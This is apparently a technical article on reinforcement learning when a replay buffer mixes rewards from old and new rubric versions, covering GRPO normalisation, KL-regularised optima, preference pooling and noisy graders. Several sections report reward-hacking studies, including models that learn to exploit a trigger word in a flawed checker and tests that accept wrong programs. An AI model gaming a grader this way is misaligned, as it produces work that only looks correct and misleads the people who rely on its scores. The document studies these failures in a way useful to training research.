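| Oldest answers allowed | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 16.5% | 29.6% |
| 10 steps | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| 60 steps | 15.3% | 26.7% |

With the ten-step limit, drawing answers uniformly gave 16.2% and 29.0%, so the priorities helped mainly with problems that the model rarely solved.

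If a rubric changed during such a run, the buffer would be most likely to replay the answers that stood out under the old rubric. For example, one pasted answer among seven summaries would have an advantage of 2.65 under the first grapefruit rubric. It could remain in the buffer with that advantage for up to ten steps after the developers added the criterion against pasting.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

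If one rubric scores a whole group of answers, GRPO removes any constant added to the scores when it subtracts the group's mean, and removes the rubric's scale when it divides by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, only the sign of the difference between their scores remains. The same is true of a larger group if its scores take only two values.

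This turns the average into a majority vote. In the grapefruit example, the first rubric favours pasting by 0.3 and the second favours the summary by 0.5. After the division, a group from either rubric pushes the policy equally hard if the groups have the same mix of answers. The policy therefore follows the rubric that scored more groups, and it switches to pasting when the first rubric's share passes 50% instead of 62.5%.

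The division matters most when an old rubric has come to give answers nearly the same score. In the earlier case, the old rubric had 90% of the records but only a tenth of the new rubric's spread, so averaging gave the new rubric slightly more influence. GRPO rescales both spreads to 1, which gives the old rubric nine times the influence of the new one.

Much of that influence could be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus a random error and argues that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of answers when the rewards came from a learned reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

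With more than two distinct scores, the distortion has no simple formula. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* computes it numerically for a reward with a diversity bonus. The division shifted the final mix of answers by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rose and fell with group size. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predictions.

Advantages keep the scale of the rewards if GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is left out. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of two groups with rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2). GRPO gives them identical advantages, but without the division they are (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains without the division. Its buffer stores each answer with its advantage,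 which is its reward minus the mean of its original group. Its experiments always give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward did change, this design would remove any constant added to all of a version's rewards but keep the size of each version's preferences, so the policy would come close to optimising the average of the versions.

### Old and new answers in one group

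The subtraction removes a version's constant only if that version scored the whole group. Some replay systems, such as Zhang and colleagues', mix old and new answers in one group. *ExGRPO* (2025) adds one replayed answer to each group of new ones.

Suppose 2 old answers and 16 new ones share a group and are all equally good, but the old rubric gave 0.9 where the new one gives 0.6. The old answers then each have an advantage of 2.83 and the new ones −0.35, so the update pushes the policy back towards its old answers even though they are no better. A difference of 0.01 between the rubrics would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. If the old rubric had given the lower scores, the old answers would each have an advantage of −2.83, and the policy would move away from them however good they were.

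Standardising fresh and replayed answers together can do harm even when the reward never changes. In *RePO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model with eight fresh and eight replayed answers per question. The model averaged 43.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks when they standardised the two sets separately, but only 27.2 when they standardised all 16 answers together. Ordinary GRPO without replay averaged 39.5. *RePO* replayed the stored answers with the highest rewards, which probably raised the shared mean and made the fresh answers look worse than they were. Zhang and colleagues also replayed only successes, and a shared mean worked well for them, perhaps because only a ninth of each group came from replay.

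Separate groups avoid the problem as long as one version scored all the old answers. If several versions scored them, the same bias returns within the old group.

GRPO has one more nonlinear step. It weights records by a probability ratio to correct for changes in the policy, but ignores a record once that ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. With common settings, a record with a positive advantage stops counting when the ratio exceeds 1.28, and one with a negative advantage stops counting when the ratio falls below 0.8. Old scores that the policy has already followed therefore drop out, while those that oppose its recent changes still count. This effect may be small in practice, since Yoo and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the ratios for replayed answers were outside the limits, even with answers up to 60 steps old.

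### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Language-model training often subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a constant η. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard solution for a reward R:

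π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(ηR(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now replace R with the weighted average of two versions. Since the weights add up to 1, the numerator splits into a product:

π_ref exp(η[w₁R₁ + w₂R₂]) = [π_ref exp(ηR₁)]^w₁ × [π_ref exp(ηR₂)]^w₂

Apart from constants, the two factors are the optimal policies π₁ and π₂ for the separate reward versions. The optimal policy for the averaged reward is therefore their normalised weighted geometric mean, proportional to π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂.

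Other methods train a policy by imitation. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, developers use a reward model to select good answers and then train the policy to reproduce them. A policy that fits this data perfectly gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. If a share w₁ of the examples comes from π₁ and the remaining share w₂ comes from π₂, the trained policy is the weighted arithmetic mean w₁π₁ + w₂π₂.

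Suppose there are three possible answers, and two reward versions have equal shares of the buffer. The first version gives its highest reward to pasting, the second gives its highest to the summary, and both give an acceptable reward to a short quotation with a comment.

| Policy | Paste | Summarise | Quote and comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for version 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Optimal for version 2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
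| Geometric mean (averaged reward) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Arithmetic mean (imitation) | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

Training on the averaged reward makes the compromise the most common answer, although a policy trained on either version alone would not produce it often. Imitation instead gives a policy that behaves half the time as if it were trained on one version, and the rest of the time as if it were trained on the other.

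Some imitation methods keep every stored answer and weight it by exp(ηr), where r is its stored score. If the answers came from the reference policy and there is one reward version, this produces the optimal policy above. With two versions, the policy is proportional to

π_ref × [w₁ exp(ηR₁) + w₂ exp(ηR₂)]

This is still the optimal policy for a single reward, but the effective reward is now

(1/η) ln[w₁ exp(ηR₁) + w₂ exp(ηR₂)]

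which is a soft maximum of the versions. It is close to the average when η is small and approaches the higher of the two scores as η grows.

The difference can change which answer is more likely. In the grapefruit example with equal shares, pasting averages 0.6 and the summary 0.7. With η = 10, their soft maxima are 0.83 and 0.74. If the reference policy produces only these two answers, with equal probability, training on the average leads to pasting 27% of the time, and weighted imitation leads to pasting 71% of the time. Weighted imitation also gives more weight to a version that gives higher scores, since adding 0.1 to all of one version's scores multiplies the weight of its records by e, about 2.7.

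Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, compares weighted imitation with methods that fit the logarithm of the policy's probabilities by squared error. With one reward version, both have the same optimum. On a mixed buffer they come apart, because squared error averages the logarithms and so leads to the geometric mean, provided that the fit allows each version its own constant and the same policy collected all the records. (If the penalty measures distance from the policy that collected each record, the targets differ even under one reward.)

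### Comparison labels from several versions

Developers who train a reward model on human comparisons may change the instructions to labelers but keep the old comparisons. The reward model then learns from the old and new comparisons together, which contain no scores to average.

With the Bradley–Terry formula, the best prediction for a pair of answers is the fraction of labels that favour the first answer. The reward model's *margin*, the difference between its two scores, is the logarithm of the odds:

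margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time under the old instructions and 30% of the time under the new ones. Reward models trained separately on the two sets of comparisons would have margins of 4.60 and −0.85, which average 1.87. If the pool has equal numbers of old and new comparisons, A wins 64.5% of them, so a reward model trained on the pool would have a margin of only 0.60.

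Pooling limits the influence of near-certain preferences. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its margin but hardly changes the pooled fraction. At other shares of old comparisons, this can reverse which response ranks higher. If 25% of the comparisons are old, the averaged margin favours A by 0.51, but A wins only 47% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher by 0.11.

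With many answers, one score per answer usually can't reproduce every pooled fraction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) found that when labels depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who gave them, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. Here, that is how often each answer beats the alternatives on average. The reward model also can't observe which instructions were in force at the time of a comparison unless developers record them with the label.

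## What does a policy do when it must choose by an averaged reward?

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest average reward, however small its lead. So even when training produces an exact weighted average of the reward versions, the policy's behaviour is rarely an average of the behaviours that training on each version separately would have produced.

### The share at which the choice flips

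Take one decision between actions A and B. The old version scores A higher by g_old, the new version scores B higher by g_new, and the old version's share is w. The policy takes A when w × g_old is larger than (1 − w) × g_new, which means

w > g_new / (g_old + g_new)

The reward gaps between pasting and summarising are 0.3 and 0.5 under the two versions, which gives the 62.5% found earlier. In the LoCA test, the reward at T1 fell from 4 to 1 while T2 stayed at 2, so T1 is worth 2 points more than T2 under the old version and 1 point less under the new one. The policy therefore still chooses T1 while more than a third of T1's records are old.

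| Old share at T1 | Average reward at T1 | Greedy choice | Reward it now earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | T1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.50 | T1 | 1 |
| 34% | 2.02 | T1 | 1 |
| 33% | 1.99 | T2 | 2 |
| 0% | 1.00 | T2 | 2 |

The old share can fall from 100% to 34% without changing what the policy does. A fall of one more percentage point then doubles the current reward it earns. When the old share is close to a third, small errors in the estimates can switch the policy back and forth between the goals. Each wrong choice reduces the averaged reward by almost nothing, but heading for T1 reduces the current reward by a full point every time.

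Across a whole environment the change is more gradual, because the share at which the policy switches goals depends on where it starts. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and reaching a goal ends the run. From a starting point five steps closer to T1 than to T2, the policy heads for the old goal, T1, until that goal's share falls to 18%. From a starting point five steps closer to T2, it switches to T2 as soon as the share drops below 53%. At any share in between, some starting points lead to T1 and others to T2.

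A policy that chooses at random, with probabilities based on the averages, also changes gradually with the old share. With the KL penalty from the previous section, η = 10 and a reference policy that favours neither goal, the probability of heading for T1 is 88% when the old share is 40%, 50% when it is one third and 8% when it is 25%. For most shares outside this range, the policy behaves much like the greedy policy.

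### Why the best achievable value is convex

As shown earlier, a fixed policy's return under an averaged reward is the average of its returns under the separate versions, so plotted against the old share it is a straight line. The optimal value at each share is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. This makes the optimal value V* *convex* in the reward:

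V*(wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂) ≤ wV*(R₁) + (1 − w)V*(R₂)

In the LoCA example without discounting, the left-hand side at equal shares is 2.5, from going to T1. On the right-hand side, the best policy for the old reward earns 4 and the best policy for the new reward earns 2, which average 3. The left-hand side is 0.5 lower because it uses one policy for both versions. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is optimal for both. The same gap explains why, in the earlier example, each rubric alone trained the assistant to search first but the mixture trained it to answer at once.

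Convexity also limits how behaviour can change with the share. As the old version's share rises, the optimal policy's return under the old reward never falls, and its return under the new reward never rises. If the policy chosen at a higher old share had a lower return under the old reward, it would need a higher return under the new reward to make up the loss. It would then also beat the policy chosen at the lower old share, where the new reward counts for more, so the learner would already have chosen it there.

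This gives developers a rough check. If a fully trained policy does worse on the old reward when the buffer holds a larger share of old records, plain averaging can't explain it. Unequal local shares could, as in the case where both versions gave A a higher reward than B but the buffer's average was higher for B.

### Compromises that no weighting selects

Whether a mixed buffer favours an action that scores acceptably under both reward versions depends on how good the compromise is. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in A, drive to B and serve two there, or serve one ride in each. The returns, with rides in A listed first, are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

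Peng and colleagues treat the two neighbourhoods as separate goals that apply at the same time, but they could equally be two reward versions, with the old one rewarding rides in A and the new one rewarding rides in B. If a share w of the rewards comes from the old version, the three plans earn averages of 3w, 2(1 − w) and 1. The first two plans both earn 1.2 when w is 40%, and at any other share one of them earns more. The balanced plan always earns 1, so it is never the best plan, whatever the weighting.

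Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) state in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that a weighted sum can't find a deterministic policy whose returns lie where the frontier of undominated policies curves inwards. A random choice between two extremes can do better than such a policy on average. If the taxi works only in A on 40% of its runs and only in B on the other 60%, it averages 1.2 rides in each, more than the balanced plan provides in either.

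That doesn't help if every run has to serve both neighbourhoods, as a fair taxi service might require. An averaged reward can't represent this preference, whatever the shares, just as it couldn't represent the earlier example's score, which was the product of a run's two totals.

A compromise response can have the highest average reward, but only for a limited range of shares. In the grapefruit example, suppose the assistant can also give a short quotation with a comment, which scores the same under both rubrics. The better of pasting and summarising always averages at least 0.675, the value at the 62.5% flip point, so a quotation that scores 0.65 never wins, while one that scores 0.7 wins when the old rubric's share is between 50% and 67%.

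In a first-in, first-out buffer that holds a million records, the assistant would keep pasting for the first 333,000 records after the rubric change. If its estimates kept up with the changing average reward, it would then switch to quoting, which neither rubric alone would have trained it to do, and after 500,000 records it would switch to summarising.

### A pendulum with two targets

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) contains the most direct test of conflicting rewards in one buffer. A learner controls a simulated pendulum, with 0 degrees pointing straight up. The first task rewards it for holding the pendulum at +90 degrees and the second for holding it at −90. Training switches between the tasks every 20,000 steps until each has had three turns. The learner doesn't observe which task is active, and its buffer keeps records from both.

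This agent learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, which was poor by either reward. The standard pendulum reward subtracts the square of the distance from the target, along with smaller penalties for speed and force. For an angle θ between the two targets, the average of the squared distances at equal shares is

½(θ − 90)² + ½(θ + 90)² = θ² + 8,100

which is smallest at 0. With a share w for the first task, the best angle is 180w − 90. The buffer held a million records and the whole run lasted 120,000 steps, so it never discarded anything. The first task's share at the end of each turn was therefore 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and 50%, and the best angles were 90, 0, 30, 0, 18 and 0 degrees. If the agent tracked the average, it should have swung back towards the first target on that task's later turns, by less each time.

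Unlike in the taxi example, the average here produces a compromise, and the behaviour changes smoothly with the share, because a squared penalty is greater for one large miss than for two medium ones. If the penalty were the distance itself, every angle between the targets would earn the same average reward at equal shares, and at any other share the best angle would be the target of the version with the larger share. If the reward were zero except within a few degrees of a target, holding the pendulum at 0 would earn nothing.

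The final angle fits the averaging claim but is not strong evidence for it. The pendulum can balance upright with almost no force. If the modified reward measures angles the short way round the circle, as the standard one does, a pendulum hanging straight down is also 90 degrees from both targets, so averaging the squared distances wouldn't explain why the agent pointed it upwards. The angles during the first task's second and third turns would be a better test, since they depend on the share.

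Kessler and colleagues write that an agent with such a buffer "will not converge", because the same situation and action appear with different rewards. But their pendulum result suggests that it can converge on an unwanted compromise. Their method, OWL, gives the network a separate output, or *head*, for each task and empties the buffer whenever the task changes. When the task was known at test time, OWL did about as well as two separately trained policies.

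### The maze results

The same paper reports a much larger failure in small grid mazes. Each maze has one wall with a door in it, and the agent sees only the squares near it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a green square. Kessler and colleagues trained on five mazes in turn, repeating the sequence three times, with 750,000 steps per maze on each visit. The shared buffer held four million records, enough to include data from all five mazes. The scores are the median proportion of successful attempts across ten runs.

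| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One head, shared buffer | 0.01 |
| Separate heads, agent infers the task | 0.59 |
| Separate heads, task known | 0.85 |
| Separate heads and a separate buffer for each task | 0.99 |

The last row shows that keeping old records need not do harm if the learner can tell which task they belong to. The shared-buffer agent's results varied widely, and a quarter of its runs scored about 0.61 or better, so sharing a buffer didn't always ruin the policy.

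The rule for earning the reward is the same in all of these mazes, but the wall and the door are in different places in each one, so the same move from what looks like the same square can have different consequences. An agent that can't see which maze it is in would struggle even if every stored reward were correct, so these mazes don't isolate a conflict between rewards.

The agents also used a Huber loss and multiplied the goal reward by 100, so if the loss had the usual threshold of 1, their estimates may not have settled on the mean. The pendulum experiment is much closer to a change of reward version than the maze experiment, even though the mazes produced more dramatic results.

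### When a noisy grader teaches the wrong answer

Research on unreliable graders provides a second kind of evidence. It concerns graders that give each answer 1 or 0 and sometimes make mistakes. The *true-positive rate* is the chance that the grader accepts a right answer, and the *false-positive rate* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. These are also the average rewards of right and wrong answers, so right answers earn more on average exactly when

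J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

is above zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of J decides the outcome of GRPO in a simplified model. If p is the fraction of the policy's answers that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −c × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

where c depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is negative, they take over, and at zero there is no trend in either direction. Above zero, a smaller J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the training needed.

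This result extends to a mixture of graders. If a share w of the labels comes from grader 1, the mixture accepts right answers at the weighted average of the two true-positive rates, and wrong answers at the weighted average of the two false-positive rates. Subtracting one from the other gives

J_mix = wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂

If a third of the labels come from a grader with a J of 0.8 and the rest come from one with a J of −0.4, the two graders cancel out.

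| Labels from | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grader | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Worse grader | 30% | 70% | −0.4 |
| One third better, two thirds worse | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This is the flip-point formula again, with right and wrong answers as the two actions. It holds under the same conditions. Each grader must make mistakes at the same rate on all right answers and on all wrong ones, and must have scored the same share of both.

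If the second condition fails, two useful graders can combine into a harmful one, through the same reversal as in the earlier example with A and B. Suppose a lenient grader accepts all right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a strict grader accepts 40% of right answers and no wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.4. If the strict grader graded 90% of the right answers in the buffer and the lenient one graded 90% of the wrong answers, right answers would have an average reward of 0.46 and wrong ones 0.54, so the policy would learn to answer wrongly.

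GRPO divides by the spread, which also moves the balance point if each group has a single grader. With the two graders in the table and 80% of the answers wrong, large groups would cancel out when the better grader scored 31% of them instead of 33%.

### Tests with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the result with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 training steps are averages over five runs.

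| Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change every time. At a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability, although the real J may have been lower because answers that exceeded the length limit always scored zero. The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning is harder to judge, because the runs were too short to show where each would have ended. The two settings with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones.

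Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, came closer to varying the share of a reward version. For each group of answers, they inverted either all the test results, with probability p, or none. This is equivalent to having an opposite grader score a share p of the groups and a correct grader score the rest. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of its advantages, so the expected advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which falls linearly as p rises and reaches zero at 50%.

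A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 374 Python problems and tested on 90 others. Its score was the average proportion of unit tests its programs passed, with small deductions for bad formatting. With a correct grader, it scored 0.890. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that when the opposite grader scored up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. A policy can thus look almost unaffected by a large minority of wrong labels until their share approaches the flip point, though the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly 3 points.

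Inverting the rewards of single answers did more harm than inverting those of whole groups at the same error rate. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864 with single answers inverted, 0.891 with whole groups inverted and 0.900 without errors. The expected rewards are identical for both kinds of error, so the difference probably comes from standardising correct and inverted rewards together, as happens when replay systems mix old and new answers in one group.

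The threshold also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that inverted the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were inverted, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

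When a penalty discourages moving away from the reference policy, the policy in Rad and colleagues' model settles between the extremes. It gives fewer wrong answers than the reference policy if J is positive and more if J is negative. Its final accuracy changes smoothly with J instead of jumping at zero, so the share of bad labels affects accuracy whether J is positive or negative.

### Graders with particular blind spots

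The strongest objection to using J is that real graders don't make mistakes at random. An outdated rubric that rewards pasted passages makes the same mistake on every pasted answer but may be accurate on everything else.

Suppose the old grader accepts every right answer and every pasted one, the new grader makes no mistakes, and each supplies half the rewards. A wrong pasted answer then gets an average reward of 0.5. On a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, an honest attempt gets an average of only 0.3, so pasting gets more reward. Yet by the J rule, training should go almost perfectly if only 5% of wrong answers are pasted, because the old grader's J is then 0.95 and the mixture's is 0.975.

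In general, pasting wrong text earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt when the old grader's share exceeds the model's chance of success. Rad and colleagues' model doesn't account for this because it treats right answers as something the policy can choose more often. On a hard question, the policy can choose its approach, but the answer may still be wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of this kind on arithmetic problems. They modified a correct checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it but usually kept its normal reasoning, and accuracy levelled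 off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

In one of Gupta and Joshi's variants, the checker accepted wrong answers with the trigger word only half the time. These answers therefore earned 0.5 on average, the same as if an outdated criterion that accepted them supplied half the rewards in a mixed buffer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model didn't learn to exploit the trigger because the advantage was too small. This fits the averaging claim, since the model could instead give honest answers, which earned more on average as they became more accurate.

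Errors in real test suites also concentrate on particular tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two groups of small models on the same 250 Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a much larger set. Before training, Zhang identified 77 tasks where the original tests accepted wrong programs. On these tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs from the first model family failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Averaging the error rate over all tasks hides this difference.

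However, the measured harm was small. After 400 steps, models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no sign of the models learning to exploit the weak tests. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training mostly rewarded existing mistakes. The "python" models, by contrast, had one simple habit that earned a reward on every problem. An outdated rubric that favours pasting is closer to the "python" case, because pasting works on almost any question.

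A grader's error rates can change as the policy improves, even if nobody revises the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Each score in a buffer reflects how accurate the grader was on the answers the policy was giving at the time, so old labels from such a grader may be more reliable than its new ones. J for the whole buffer can therefore change without a new reward version.

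### The missing experiment

These grader studies use fresh answers, with either error rates that the researchers fix in advance or test suites that stay the same throughout. None trains on old records from an earlier grader. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change over time, but their experiments don't include changing rates.

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied the age of the oldest policy whose records remained in the replay buffer. Atari agents generally did better with data from more recent policies, except in games where rewards are rare, such as Private Eye. In those games, agents trained only on recent data often failed to find the reward at all. The scoring rule never changed, so these results show how old behaviour affects training but not how old scores do.

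The robot experiments by Yang and colleagues included outdated data, but the change was in the strength of the robot's actuators, not the reward. Training on only the newest records lowered the average return by 154 when the actuators lost 40% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they lost 50%. The experiments didn't directly control the share of outdated records, which fell as each run collected new data.

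No published experiment seems to vary the share of old labels while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could easily run one by scoring a fixed set of answers with two rubrics, choosing at random which answers keep the old score, and training the same model at a range of old shares. In the grapefruit example, a learner that averages should switch from pasting to summarising when the old share falls below 62.5%. A learner that minimises absolute error should switch at 50%, and one that draws records in proportion to their error, without correction, should switch at about 74%.

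## Does an old reward stop counting once its records are deleted or rescored?

Deleting or rescoring old records stops a learner from training on the old scores, but it doesn't undo the training already done on them. The old reward can still influence the Q-values and the policy. After rescoring, it also still influences which behaviour the buffer contains.

### Relabelling the whole buffer

The best-known example of *relabelling*, which replaces every stored reward with a score from the current reward version, is *PEBBLE*. It works in these steps:

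1. A simulated robot explores for 10,000 steps without a task. Its only reward is for reaching situations unlike those already in the buffer.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the system trains a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. The system rescores every record in the buffer with the updated reward model, including the records from the exploration stage.
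4. An off-policy algorithm trains the policy on the buffer, while new records receive scores from the current reward model.
5. After a fixed number of steps, the teacher compares more clips and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested how much relabelling helps on Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. The teacher was a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward. It made 1,400 comparisons in sessions of 70, so each run went through 20 versions of the reward model. The researchers started with a basic version of the method, added relabelling, then added the exploration stage, and averaged ten runs of each setup. Relabelling improved the robot's walking, and exploration improved it further. The researchers present these results as learning curves and call the gain from relabelling significant, but they give no figure for it.

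This experiment is the most direct evidence that mixed reward versions harm a learner, but the teacher's standard never changed. The early versions were poor because the system had fitted them to few comparisons, only 70 for the first. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of replacing bad estimates of one goal, not the effect of replacing one goal with another.

Relabelling is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on a language model's comparisons and rescores all stored records whenever the reward model changes.

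Relabelling takes little compute when the reward model is small. It would take more for the research assistant, whose judge is a language model. Rescoring 10,000 answers against ten criteria would require 100,000 checks, and the buffer would have to store all the judge's inputs, including the retrieved sources.

### What relabelling leaves in the data

Relabelling doesn't change which answers the buffer contains. In the earlier example, 7,250 of the 10,000 answers to the grapefruit question were pasted and 2,750 were summaries, largely because the first rubric had rewarded pasting. After relabelling, pasted answers average 0.3 and summaries 0.8, so a lookup table would rank them correctly.

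The imbalance still affects methods that imitate stored answers. With the exponential weighting described earlier and η = 2, the trained policy would paste 49% of the time, compared with 27% if the buffer held equal numbers of both answers. Every score is up to date in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often earlier policies wrote each answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) goes much further. It takes the starting model of an earlier reinforcement-learning run and trains it to imitate all of that run's responses, correct and incorrect, in their original order. This training ignores the rewards, yet according to the paper's title it can recover the reinforcement learning. The likely reason is that the reward had already changed the policy that produced each batch, so imitating the batches in order leads the new model along a similar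 path, even if the old scores have been erased.

The current reward model can also be partly out of date. *PEBBLE* keeps every comparison, so after the last session 95% of them come from earlier sessions. This is harmless if the teacher's standard stays the same. But if the developers give the teacher new instructions after ten sessions, then five sessions later 700 of the 1,050 comparisons, or two-thirds, still follow the old ones. Relabelling then gives all records scores from one reward version, but that version has learned partly from the old instructions. To remove their influence, the developers would have to discard the old comparisons or collect them again.

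### Storing the parts of a reward

If a reward combines several parts, the buffer can store the parts separately and the algorithm can combine them when it draws a record. For a rubric, this means storing the mark for each criterion. Reweighting or dropping a criterion then takes only arithmetic, but adding one still requires the judge to go back and mark the old answers on it.

Abels, Roijers and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a game in which a cart mines two ores, sells them and burns fuel. Each record stores the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used. The prices change during training, but the algorithm calculates rewards from the stored amounts using whichever prices it needs, so no reward is out of date.

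The researchers' main network takes the prices as input and trains on each record twice, once with the current prices and once with prices from earlier in the run. They compared it with a version that trained only on current prices and with a network that did not receive the prices. They also tried adding a second buffer that keeps complete episodes with widely differing returns. The table gives the average *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return, when prices changed abruptly every 50,000 steps.

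| Network | Ordinary buffer | With the diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Current and earlier prices | 0.253 | 0.180 |
| Current prices only | 0.347 | 0.210 |
| Prices not given as input | 0.324 | 0.285 |

The diverse buffer helped all three networks, even though the rewards were already correct. The ordinary buffer had filled up with behaviour suited to recent prices, which did little to help the networks learn what to do under new ones. In the last 250,000 steps, the diverse buffer cut the main network's regret from 0.184 to 0.068. It made almost no difference when prices changed gradually, because the ordinary buffer still held records that were useful for the next prices.

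Training only on current prices, which is equivalent to relabelling the whole buffer at each price change, gave higher regret than also training on earlier prices. Abels and colleagues explain that this version does nothing to preserve what the network learned under past prices. That loss matters if similar prices return, but it would matter less for a rubric that the developers have permanently abandoned.

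Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found harm from *hindsight relabelling*, which is easy to confuse with rescoring. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, they studied robots that receive a set of weights for several objectives, such as speed and low energy use. Hindsight relabelling keeps the recorded rewards but replaces the weights the robot was following with the trade-off it happened to achieve. If a hopping robot falls after a brief shuffle, that shuffle is recorded as the trade-off the robot was asked to make.

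Across four algorithms and nine simulated tasks, hindsight relabelling made performance worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. The networks had trained on too narrow a range of weights. In those 19 combinations, the policies lost more than a tenth of their original performance on an average of 69% of possible weightings. Relabelling a random half of the records did no measurable harm on one hopping task, but relabelling all of them did severe harm. Replacing the requested weights with a blend of 75% requested and 25% achieved restored performance in 16 of the 19.

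Together with the mining experiment, these results suggest that a network taking the weights as input should keep training on a range of weights. The results are not evidence against rescoring records with a newer reward.

### Old rewards in the Q-values

Relabelling immediately corrects the reward in each Q-learning target, but the target also includes the value of the best next action, which still comes from a table learned under the old reward. This error fades as new estimates replace old ones.

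Call it a *full backup* when the algorithm recomputes every entry once from the current table. As shown earlier, each full backup shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ, so after k backups

largest error ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

At a discount factor of 0.99, the error halves after about 69 backups and falls by 99% after 458. At 0.9, these reductions take 7 and 44 backups.

This is the worst case. If every run ends within n steps, n backups remove the error completely, because no reward follows the last step. A research assistant that searches once and then answers needs only two backups. If the error is the same for every action in a situation, it doesn't change what the policy does there.

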